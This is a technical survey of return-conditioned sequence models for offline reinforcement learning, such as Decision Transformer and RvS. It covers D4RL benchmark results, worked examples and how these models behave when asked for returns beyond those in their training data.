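# Return-conditioned sequence models and diffusion planners, and the problem of out-of-distribution returns

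## Background on logged behaviour, returns and requests

Return-conditioned models learn from records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward it earned. A user then requests an amount of reward, and the model produces the kind of behaviour that tended to earn that amount in the records. Some of these models output one action at a time. Others, called diffusion planners, turn random noise into a whole plan of future states through many small corrections. Both kinds belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions to earn reward, and researchers test them mostly on simulated robots.

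These models are attractive because training them is ordinary prediction, which engineers know how to do well. But people who build them usually want better behaviour than the records contain, so they ask for a higher total reward than any in the records. Training does not determine what the model does when given such a request.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step $t$, an agent observes a state $s_t$, which for a walking robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the recorded sequence of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

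The return of a trajectory is the sum of all its rewards. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the sum from that step to the end of the episode at step $T$:

$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

An episode with rewards 1, 0 and 3 has a return of 4, and its returns-to-go are 4, 3 and 3. Some methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so reaching a goal sooner gives a higher return.

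A reinforcement learning agent usually learns by trying actions, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment during training. The behaviour policy is whatever process chose the actions in the dataset. It may be an old controller, a person, or a mixture of several programs, and is often unknown. Offline learning suits fields such as robotics, driving and healthcare, where logs are plentiful and experiments are expensive or dangerous. It is also harder, as Murphy explains, because the log does not contain the outcomes of untried actions and the learner cannot try them.

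### Copying the log, or learning values from it

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the logged action from the logged state, without using rewards. This can work well if an expert produced the data, although a small mistake may carry the policy into states that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. If the data are of mixed quality, the policy reproduces both the good and the bad behaviour. One remedy is to rank the trajectories by return and clone only the best, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents as a simple case of doing reinforcement learning through supervised learning. However, the model then learns nothing from the discarded trajectories.

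The more traditional approach uses rewards to learn a value function. This is an estimate of the future return from a state, or, in the form usually written $Q(s,a)$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Dynamic programming computes such values from a recursive fact: the value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the value of the state that comes next. Q-learning, the best-known sampled version, takes one logged step from $s$ to $s'$ and moves its estimate towards

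$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Good news about a late state thereby spreads back to earlier ones, even across trajectories. Given one trajectory from A to B and another from B to C, a value-based learner can work out how to get from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this property stitching. But the method trains its estimates on targets built from those same estimates, and with neural networks the process can diverge. Offline there is a further hazard. The maximum may select an action that the log never contains, and no new experience will correct an inflated estimate of its value.

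Return conditioning is between the two. It keeps the supervised training of behaviour cloning and adds the return as an extra input, so poor trajectories stay in the training set as examples of how to get a poor return. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) treats return conditioning and behaviour cloning as cases of a policy that takes a "command" along with the state. The policy is return-conditioned if the command contains only a desired return, and it reduces to behaviour cloning if the command is empty.

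### What a conditioned policy computes

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training loss as

$$-\sum_{\text{trajectories}} \; \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where $g$ is the return that the trajectory went on to achieve. Minimising it makes each logged action as probable as possible given the state and the return. At use, the user replaces $g$ with a target return of their own choosing.

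With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the policy that minimises this loss is the behaviour policy's own distribution of actions among the cases that ended in return $g$. Write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy and $P_\beta$ for probabilities in the data it generates. Bayes' rule then gives the central formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

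The conditioned policy's probability of an action in a given state is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, multiplied by the probability of the target return after the action and divided by the overall probability of the target return in that state. Conditioning therefore makes an action more likely if the target return is more probable after that action than in the state overall, and less likely if it is less probable. An action that the behaviour policy never takes in a state keeps a probability of zero there whatever the target, so in this ideal form the method only reweights actions that the behaviour policy already takes in each state.

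Suppose a log contains 100 episodes that start from the same state. The agent went left in 80 of them, of which 60 had a return of 2 and 20 had a return of 4. It went right in the other 20, of which 10 had a return of 4 and 10 had a return of 8.

| Target return | Episodes that went left | Episodes that went right | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
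| 8 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

The behaviour policy goes right with probability 0.2. Half of the episodes that went right returned 4, and 30 of the 100 episodes returned 4, so the formula gives $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.3 = 1/3$ for a target of 4. For a target of 8, it gives $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = 1$.

Behaviour cloning on the same log would choose right a fifth of the time. A value-based learner would compare the average returns, 2.5 for left and 6 for right, and always choose right. The policy conditioned on 4 chooses left twice as often as right, even though left is much worse on average, because most of the episodes that returned 4 went left. Conditioning on 8 gives the better action but does not guarantee a return of 8, since only half of the episodes that went right achieved it.

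For a target of 12, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula is undefined and the log contains no evidence about which way to go. The denominator, $P_\beta(g \mid s)$, is the target's return coverage, which is 0.3 for a target of 4, 0.1 for 8 and 0 for 12. Coverage can also be zero inside the range of logged returns, as it is for a target of 6. It also depends on the state. If episodes from another starting point had often returned 12, the training data would include that target, but not paired with this state. A target is out-of-distribution whether it is missing from the whole log or only from the episodes that pass through this state. It may still be attainable, meaning that some behaviour could reach it from here, and the log may not show whether it is. For example, going right and then doing something untried might earn 12.

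Although the ratio is zero over zero at 12, a neural network given 12 as an input still outputs probabilities for left and right. No training example pairs this state with 12, so the network's output there does not affect the loss, and two networks that fit all 100 episodes equally well could give opposite answers. The answer depends on how the network extends the pattern it learned at 2, 4 and 8. It may well sensibly treat 12 as "8 or better" and go right, but the training objective does not require this.

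### Where the idea came from

From the beginning, the method included the option of requesting more reward than had ever been achieved, in the hope that the learner would extrapolate sensibly. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the learner rewards as commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of having it predict them. Any stretch of past experience can serve as a correct example of obeying the command for whatever reward it actually earned. One of the options he listed for choosing the request was twice the largest cumulative reward ever achieved.

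Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. For small discrete problems, they estimated the conditioned policy by counting. They took the logged segments that start in the given state and achieve the desired return in the desired time, and set each action's probability to the fraction of those segments that begin with it. This is the same calculation as in the example of the 100 episodes, with a time limit added. In larger problems a query would often match no segment, so they trained a neural network to generalise to unseen states and commands. They give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should be able to infer that a faster ball needs a harder hit.

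Srivastava and colleagues' agent also kept collecting data. It trained on its best episodes so far, aimed for a somewhat higher return, added the new episodes to its store and trained again. For these exploratory episodes, they drew the desired return at random between the mean return of the best episodes and one standard deviation above it. For evaluation they used the mean, assuming that the agent could repeat returns close to those already observed. A badly chosen request during exploration produced one poor episode, which joined the training data with its true return. An offline learner cannot correct its errors this way because it collects no new episodes.

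On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Srivastava and colleagues gave one trained agent a range of desired returns and averaged 100 episodes for each. They found a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested and achieved returns. The agent could still produce low returns on request, although most of its later training had used episodes with returns close to the maximum. Some other agents failed to produce very low returns when asked. Appending the command to the state gave very inconsistent results. Designs in which the command multiplies the network's internal signals worked better, since they make the network's output more likely to depend on the command.

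Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. They derived it by asking for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay close to the behaviour that generated the data. The solution splits into two parts. Given a return $Z$, the trajectories should be distributed as they were in the data. All the improvement comes from the second part, which changes how often the agent aims at each return:

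$$p_{\text{new}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(Z)\, e^{Z/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger preference for high returns. A return that never occurs in the data has $p_{\text{data}}(Z) = 0$, and multiplying zero by an exponential leaves zero. Taken literally, then, the derivation never recommends a target outside the data. In practice Kumar and colleagues approximated the distribution of targets with a bell curve, whose upper tail has no such limit, and at evaluation they requested one standard deviation above its mean. They reported that a significant gap remained between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

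In all of this work, the agent could gather new experience. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets, and after that most of the evidence came from one benchmark.

### The D4RL locomotion datasets

That benchmark is D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020 as a collection of fixed datasets, each with a simulator for testing policies trained on the data. Its most common tasks use three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling, within a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses all three robots.

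Three kinds of dataset recur for each robot, and they differ in the returns they contain:

- **Medium.** Fu and colleagues trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard online algorithm, stopped early, and recorded one million steps of the half-trained result. Its performance is roughly a third of the expert's.
- **Medium-replay.** This is everything the algorithm had stored on its way to the medium level, so it runs from clumsy early attempts up to medium performance. It is also much smaller, with about 201,000 steps for Hopper and 101,000 for each of the other two in the first release.
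- **Medium-expert.** Equal amounts of medium and expert data make up two million steps. Returns should therefore cluster around two levels, with thinner coverage in between.

How common a requested return is depends on the dataset. For example, a return close to the expert's is common in medium-expert datasets but rare or absent in medium ones.

Raw returns differ greatly between robots, so papers report a normalised score:

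$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

A policy that acts at random gets a normalised score of 0, and the reference expert gets 100. The expert's raw return is about 12,135 on HalfCheetah, 4,592 on Walker2d and 3,234 on Hopper. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that all datasets for one robot share the same two reference points, so scores on medium and medium-expert are directly comparable. Scores can exceed 100. When Fu and colleagues cloned the Hopper medium-expert data, the clone earned a raw return of 3,621, or 111.9 after normalisation.

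The other cloning results show why a return label might help. Moving from medium to medium-expert data raised the cloned Hopper policy's score from 29.0 to 111.9, but HalfCheetah went from 36.1 to 35.8 and Walker2d fell from 9.9 to 6.4, even though half of the medium-expert data came from an expert. A return label gives the model a way to distinguish the expert half from the medium half, which plain cloning lacks.

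Fu and colleagues note that the benchmark's tasks do not explore randomness in the environment in depth. This favours return conditioning, because the guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for it requires an environment with very little randomness.

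## Training a sequence model on returns and running it

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) learns from fixed logs using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which takes a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Its tokens are the returns-to-go, states and actions of a trajectory, rather than the pieces of text used in a language model.

### From a logged trajectory to a trained network

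The method first turns each step of a trajectory into three tokens, in the order return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, state $s_t$, action $a_t$, and joins the steps into one sequence. An episode with rewards 1, 0 and 3 becomes $4, s_1, a_1, 3, s_2, a_2, 3, s_3, a_3$. Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of rewards so that the action would depend on the reward still to come.

Each training example is a window of $K$ consecutive steps. Each step has a return-to-go, a state and an action, so the window contains $3K$ tokens. For the D4RL robots, $K$ was 20. Three linear layers, one for each type of token, turn the tokens into vectors of 128 numbers, and a normalisation step puts these on a common scale. The network then adds a learned vector for the timestep, which is the same for all three tokens of a step. The timestep matters because a return-to-go of 500 is easy to reach from the start of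 a Hopper episode but out of reach ten steps before the end.

The vectors then pass through layers of attention, which mix information between tokens. Each layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from token $i$, and outputs a weighted average of values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\langle q_i, k_m \rangle}}$$

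Token $j$ gets a large weight if its key matches the query of token $i$. (These values are vectors, unrelated to value functions.) The restriction to $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so each output depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The network predicts $a_t$ from its output at the position of $s_t$, so the prediction can use $\hat{R}_t$, $s_t$ and everything before them in the window, but not $a_t$ itself, which the network could otherwise copy.

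For continuous actions such as motor torques, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and logged actions, averaged over the window. For discrete actions, it is the log loss from the previous section. Chen and colleagues also tried training the network to predict states and returns, but this did not improve performance. Their D4RL model was tiny by language-model standards, with three layers and one attention head, and they trained it for 100,000 gradient steps.

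### Running the model

During training, the log supplies every return-to-go. At use the future rewards do not exist yet, so the user supplies the first value, and the program obtains each later one by subtracting the reward just received. Suppose a user asks for 3,600 on Hopper and the robot's first three rewards happen to be 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4:

| Step | Target given to the model | Reward received | Target for the next step |
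|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600.0 | 2.9 | 3,597.1 |
| 2 | 3,597.1 | 3.1 | 3,594.0 |
| 3 | 3,594.0 | 3.4 | 3,590.6 |

At step 3 the model takes $3600, s_1, a_1, 3597.1, s_2, a_2, 3594, s_3$ as input and outputs $a_3$. Once the episode is longer than the window, the oldest step drops out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the loop is closed, meaning that the model receives the actual rewards and states at every step instead of producing a complete plan once.

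Subtracting each reward from the target gives the model inputs of the same form as in training, where successive returns-to-go also differ by one reward. But if the robot falls behind, the inputs can stop resembling the training data. In a logged episode, the return-to-go at the last step equals the last reward. A robot that has earned only 3,000 of the 3,600 with one step left still has a target of about 600, and no logged trajectory has a return-to-go that high at its last step. A target that was reasonable at the start can therefore become unattainable.

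Chen and colleagues requested returns of 6,000 on HalfCheetah, 3,600 on Hopper and 5,000 on Walker2d. They based the Hopper and Walker2d targets on expert performance, and both are about 10% above the returns of D4RL's reference experts. For HalfCheetah, they found that a target of half expert performance worked better because its datasets contain lower returns. On Atari games, they requested roughly the highest return in the dataset for Breakout and Pong, and roughly five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest.

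### The 2021 results and what became of them

Chen and colleagues mainly compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that keeps its value estimates low to counter overestimation. On Atari, they trained on 1% of the transitions that an earlier game-playing agent had logged (500,000 of 50 million). They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout against 211.1 for CQL, though its three training runs varied widely. It was slightly ahead on Seaquest (2.5 against 1.7), slightly behind on Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and far behind on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2).

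On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. However, Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper, and Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *RvS* that those scores came from the first release of the datasets, which had faults that a later release fixed. When they reran CQL on the corrected data, it averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) also found CQL ahead, by 83.6 to 77.5.

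Decision Transformer's advantage on delayed rewards has held up better. Chen and colleagues altered the Hopper datasets so that the whole return arrived at the final step. On medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Bhargava and colleagues did the same to all nine datasets, and CQL's average halved to 40.8 while Decision Transformer's stayed at 76.6. A value-based learner has to pass the final reward back through the episode one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go includes that reward at every step from the beginning.

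Key-to-Door is an extreme case of delayed reward. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and in a third room earns a reward for reaching a door, but only if it picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained on random behaviour, which succeeds about 3% of the time. With 10,000 trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and CQL in 13.3%. With 1,000, Decision Transformer succeeded in 71.8%.

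### A two-layer network instead of a transformer

These results reflect two changes, the return input and the transformer. Emmons and colleagues kept the return input but dropped the transformer. Their method, RvS (for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning"), joins the return to the current state and feeds both, without any history, to an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which predicts the action.

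They also expressed the return differently, as the average reward over the rest of the episode:

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H - t + 1} \sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'}$$

Here $H$ is the maximum episode length, even if the episode ends early, and the missing steps count as zero reward. Emmons and colleagues found this detail important. Suppose a robot is halfway through a 1,000-step episode, earns 3 per step for another 100 steps and then falls. Its average reward is 0.6 over the 500 steps that remained, but it would be 3 over the 100 steps before the fall, the same as for a robot that never fell. An average also stays roughly level during a steady run, whereas a return-to-go shrinks from thousands to almost nothing and is hard to interpret without the timestep.

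The table gives the scores that Emmons and colleagues compiled on the corrected datasets, averaged over the three robots. They took the Decision Transformer scores from Chen and colleagues and ran the other methods themselves.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.8 |
| Cloning the best 10% | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 | 74.0 |
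| RvS with returns | 57.8 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| CQL | 65.5 | 77.1 | 99.1 | 80.6 |

The small network comes within three points of the transformer, so most of the gain over plain cloning on these tasks does not require attention. This makes sense because the simulated robots' current state already contains what is needed to choose an action. On Atari, Chen and colleagues found that a simple network given only the current step performed worse than their transformer.

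A sequence model does not have to use attention. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022) replaces the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of sequence network, and reports that this version could hold a pendulum upright, a task Decision Transformer had difficulty with. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023) replaces attention with filters over neighbouring tokens.

But RvS needed careful tuning. Networks larger than usual tended to work best, probably because one network has to represent behaviour at every level of return. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training to prevent overfitting, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Prediction loss on held-out data was a poor basis for choosing these settings. On simulated kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical losses produced returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Emmons and colleagues also tuned the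 target return for each task, and they note that choosing it without access to the environment is an unsolved problem.

Conditioning on returns did not always work best either. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze, RvS averaged 25.6 when conditioned on returns and 53.5 when conditioned on the goal's location. On the kitchen tasks the averages were 1.0 and 54.0. A return specifies how well the episode should turn out, but not where the robot should go.

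### Return conditioning against filtering

In the second row of the table, cloning the best tenth of the trajectories, with no return input, does about as well as Decision Transformer. Return conditioning may therefore only be helping the model find the good trajectories and copy them.

Chen and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, and tested it by ranking the data by episode return and cloning the best 10%, 25%, 40% or 100%. Over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including a simple arm-reaching task, they reported an average score of 56.7 for cloning the best 10%, 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning everything. On Key-to-Door with 10,000 trajectories, cloning only the successful episodes reached 95.1%, slightly more than Decision Transformer. They objected that the best percentage varies between datasets and that finding it requires trials in the environment.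 This is a fair objection, but someone also has to choose Decision Transformer's target return.

The results on Atari were different. On Pong, with the same network settings, cloning the best 10% of the data scored 2.5, cloning all of it scored 85.2, and Decision Transformer scored 106.1. The training data was only 1% of the log, so discarding nine tenths of it left too little to learn from, whereas return conditioning uses all of it.

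Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, revisited the delayed-reward versions of the D4RL datasets, where Decision Transformer had looked strongest. A small network that cloned the best 10% of trajectories averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for Decision Transformer and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. One would expect filtering to suffice when rewards are delayed. If the whole return arrives at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step, so it conveys only how good the whole trajectory was, which is the same information a filter uses. With rewards throughout, the return-to-go can also identify a good finish to a poor episode, which a filter on whole trajectories would discard.

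Still, the poor trajectories seem to help. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data, its average fell to 72.9. Bhargava and colleagues added data in order of decreasing return. They found that adding more never made Decision Transformer worse, whereas plain behavior cloning did best with the top 20–40% of the data and got much worse as more was added.

Two smaller experiments show how conditioned models use their data. Emmons and colleagues gave RvS a range of targets on Walker2d medium-expert, which contains data from one medium and one expert policy. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70 and a target of 110 produced about 105, with no scores in between. The network had learned two behaviours and switched between them, much as a filter would. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 nodes and steered it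 towards short paths. Its paths were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them were not part of any logged walk, so the model had stitched them together from pieces of different walks. In this experiment, the model generated its own returns-to-go, weighted towards short paths, but Chen and colleagues did not use this method on the benchmarks.

On the locomotion tasks, filtering accounts for nearly all of the improvement over plain behavior cloning. The case for return conditioning is stronger when the dataset is small or when a user wants several levels of performance from one model.

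### Searching for a high return instead of requesting one

The concurrent paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which needs no target return. The model predicts the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in a trajectory, so it can generate possible futures, and a search picks one with a high predicted return.

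Every number is rounded to one of 100 bins and becomes a separate token. Hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has 3, so with the reward and the return-to-go a single step takes 16 tokens, compared with three in Decision Transformer. The choice of bins can greatly affect performance. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, bins of equal width scored 40.8 and bins holding equal amounts of data scored 95.0, because the wide range of velocities made the equal-width bins too coarse for the expert's precise movements.

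The search adapts beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several partial sentences and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. Here it works as follows:

1. Starting from the current state and a few recent steps, the model proposes many continuations one step long, choosing among the tokens that it considers probable.
2. The program scores each candidate by the sum of its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return-to-go from where it ends.
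3. It keeps the 256 best candidates, extends each by another step, and repeats until they are 15 steps long.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best candidate, and the search starts again from the state that results.

The return-to-go in the score keeps the search from favouring early rewards at the expense of later ones. It estimates the return the behaviour policy would get from that point, so it tends to understate what a better policy could achieve, but Janner and colleagues found it good enough to guide the search on the locomotion tasks. The candidates mostly stay close to the logged behaviour because they come from a model of it. A planner that can try any action may pick one whose predicted reward is high only because the model is wrong about it.

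Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine corrected locomotion datasets, against 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. However, it could take several seconds to choose one action, which is too slow to control most robots in real time. On AntMaze, where the only reward comes at the goal, Janner and colleagues replaced the predicted return-to-go with a value function from a Q-learning method. The combination averaged 84.0, against 63.2 for the Q-learning method alone and 11.8 for Decision Transformer. Few logged trajectories in AntMaze cover the whole route, and the value function allowed the planner to join parts of different trajectories.

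### Choosing the action and feeding in the return

A model that outputs actions can sample from its predicted distribution, take the most probable action or take the mean. In the earlier log of 100 episodes, the policy conditioned on a return of 4 goes right with probability 1/3. Sampling from it earns about 3.7 on average, while always taking the more probable action, left, earns 2.5. If the two actions were numbers, −1 for left and +1 for right, a network trained on squared error would output their mean, −1/3, which may be worse than either action.

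Decision Transformer outputs a mean action on the robot tasks, which works because good actions there tend to be similar. For discrete actions, a common implementation takes the most probable one. Emmons and colleagues found that on goal-reaching tasks, a distribution over discretised actions, which can represent left and right separately, did as well as or better than a single bell curve.

Recent work has concentrated on where the return enters the network. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, observed that successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward in between. A window of them therefore contains the latest one, which is the request, and a list of past rewards, which in a standard problem add nothing to the past states and actions. Their model, DDT, leaves returns out of the token sequence. The transformer processes only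 states and actions, and the latest return then rescales and shifts its output $x$:

$$x' = \gamma(\hat{R}_t)\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned linear functions of the return. This technique, adaptive layer normalisation, comes from image generation.

DDT raised the average on the nine locomotion datasets from 75.0 to 82.6, although nearly half of the gain came from Hopper medium alone, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. When Wang and colleagues kept the original design and only hid the older returns from the attention layers, the average was almost unchanged at 75.3, so the redundant returns were probably not the main problem. The improvement seems to come from letting the return act directly on the output. This fits a 2019 finding by Srivastava and colleagues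 that a command works better when it multiplies the network's signals than when it is one more input. Because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear in the return, a very high target pushes them in proportion, to values that never occurred in training.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compares more options. Its model, SlimDT, can add the return before or after the transformer. Either way the sequence is a third shorter, which reduces the computation for attention to about 4/9 of what it was. Rescaling the output worked best on the locomotion tasks but failed on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand in which small movements can change the reward abruptly. Past rewards did carry useful information on Adroit, and the best method there was to use attention to mix the whole window of returns into the states before the transformer.

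Attaching the raw return to the state failed on Adroit, but first expanding the return into a vector of 64 numbers gave an average score of 45.6, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer. SlimDT's headline average of 53.1 uses the best of eight attention variants for each task. The best single variant averaged 48.3, which is the fairer figure for someone who has to choose one in advance.

These experiments also used targets of 12,000 on HalfCheetah and 7,200 on Hopper, twice those Chen and colleagues used in 2021. The Hopper target was more than twice the reference expert's return. The SlimDT paper describes setting the initial target above the theoretical maximum as general practice, and states that targets that are too high or too low impair performance.

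## Testing what happens when the target exceeds the data

Researchers often request returns far higher than any in the data, and sometimes the model does well anyway. To find out how a particular model responds, they run a target sweep, in which they try many target returns, from low ones to some well above any in the data, and compare each with the return the model achieves.

### Running and reading a target sweep

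A sweep needs a trained model, its dataset and a simulator:

1. Compute the return of every trajectory in the dataset. Note the maximum and how common the other returns are.
2. Choose evenly spaced targets that start low and continue well past the maximum.
3. Run the model for a few dozen episodes at each target, subtracting rewards from the target as usual, and average the returns.
4. Train the model again with other random seeds and repeat the runs.
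5. Plot the achieved return against the target, with a diagonal where the two are equal and a vertical line at the dataset maximum.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, spaced their targets 100 apart in raw return, ran 30 episodes at each and used five seeds. Using several seeds matters more than usual here because two training runs that respond similarly to returns in the data can respond differently to a target beyond them.

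Past the vertical line, the curve may keep tracking the diagonal, which means that the model achieves higher returns than any it was trained on. It may instead level off into a plateau, where the achieved return is below the target but doesn't drop as the target rises. Or it may collapse, with the achieved return falling as the target rises. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) describes tracking as hard or even impossible with poor data, and presents a training method that aims for a plateau.

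The height of a plateau also matters. A horizontal line at the score of plain behaviour cloning gives a baseline for a model with no target. If the plateau is near the dataset maximum, the model responds to an excessive target with the best behaviour it has learned, but if it is near the cloning line, the model has probably reverted to average behaviour.

The curve below the dataset maximum helps explain the curve above it. If both parts are flat, the target has no effect anywhere. A staircase, like the one RvS produced on Walker2d medium-expert, means the model has learned only a few distinct behaviours. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) reports that in highly random environments, the achieved return may not correlate with the target even within the range of the data.

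### Collapse in a small network, plateau in a transformer

Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS and Decision Transformer across a range of target returns on the three Walker2d datasets. On medium-replay, RvS's score rose with the target, peaked near the dataset's maximum return and then dropped quickly. On medium and medium-expert, it was much more stable at high targets. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the low returns of most medium-replay trajectories, which leave the network few examples from which to learn what a high target means. Decision Transformer was stable at high targets on all three datasets.

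They then requested the expert's return, a normalised score of 100, on all nine locomotion datasets and averaged the results over 10 seeds. The table compares these averages with the scores Emmons and colleagues reported for RvS after tuning the target for each task.

| Dataset | Tuned target | RvS, tuned target | RvS, expert target | Decision Transformer, expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 40 | 41.6 | 16.2 | 42.5 |
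| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 40 | 38.0 | −0.4 | 34.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 110 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| Hopper medium | 60 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 90 | 73.5 | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110 | 101.7 | 108.8 | 95.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 90 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 90 | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110 | 106.0 | 102.2 | 99.8 |
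| Average | | 71.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

RvS scored 7 points lower on average with the expert target than with the tuned one, and all of the loss came from HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the score fell from 38.0 to −0.4, slightly worse than acting at random. On the six Hopper and Walker2d datasets, RvS did about as well with the expert target as with the tuned one (80.4 against 79.0 on average).

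The tuned targets suggest why. RvS did best on HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay with a target of 40, and the expert's return was two and a half times that. On every other dataset except Hopper medium, the expert's return was within 10 points of the tuned target. How far the request exceeds the useful range seems to matter a great deal.

Decision Transformer scored 34.5 on the dataset where RvS collapsed. But its scores varied by about 20 points between seeds on both Hopper medium-replay and Walker2d medium-expert, which a flat average curve doesn't show.

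The Atari results have the same pattern. On Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues used the same targets as Chen and colleagues, roughly five times the highest return in the data. RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2, compared with 15.4 and 2.5 for Decision Transformer. On Breakout and Pong, where the target was roughly the dataset maximum, RvS still scored lower than Decision Transformer but reached 126.9 and 75.7.

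Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer's performance stays stable when the target exceeds the data because the model can ignore the target. The return has its own token, and the attention layers can give that token little weight while still predicting logged actions well from the states. RvS joins the return to the state in a single input, so it cannot use attention to reduce the return's weight.

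To test this, they built a version of Decision Transformer that joins the state and return at each step into one token. Over 10 seeds, this version's score followed the target closely, then fell quickly once the target was outside the data, so using a transformer is not enough to prevent collapse. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues found more direct evidence in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024). In a Decision Transformer trained on medium-replay data from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the first attention layer gave most of its weight to state tokens and very little to returns.

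### What decides the output at an unseen return

The training loss does not constrain the network's output at an unseen return, so the output there depends on the network's design and on random factors in training, such as the initial weights.

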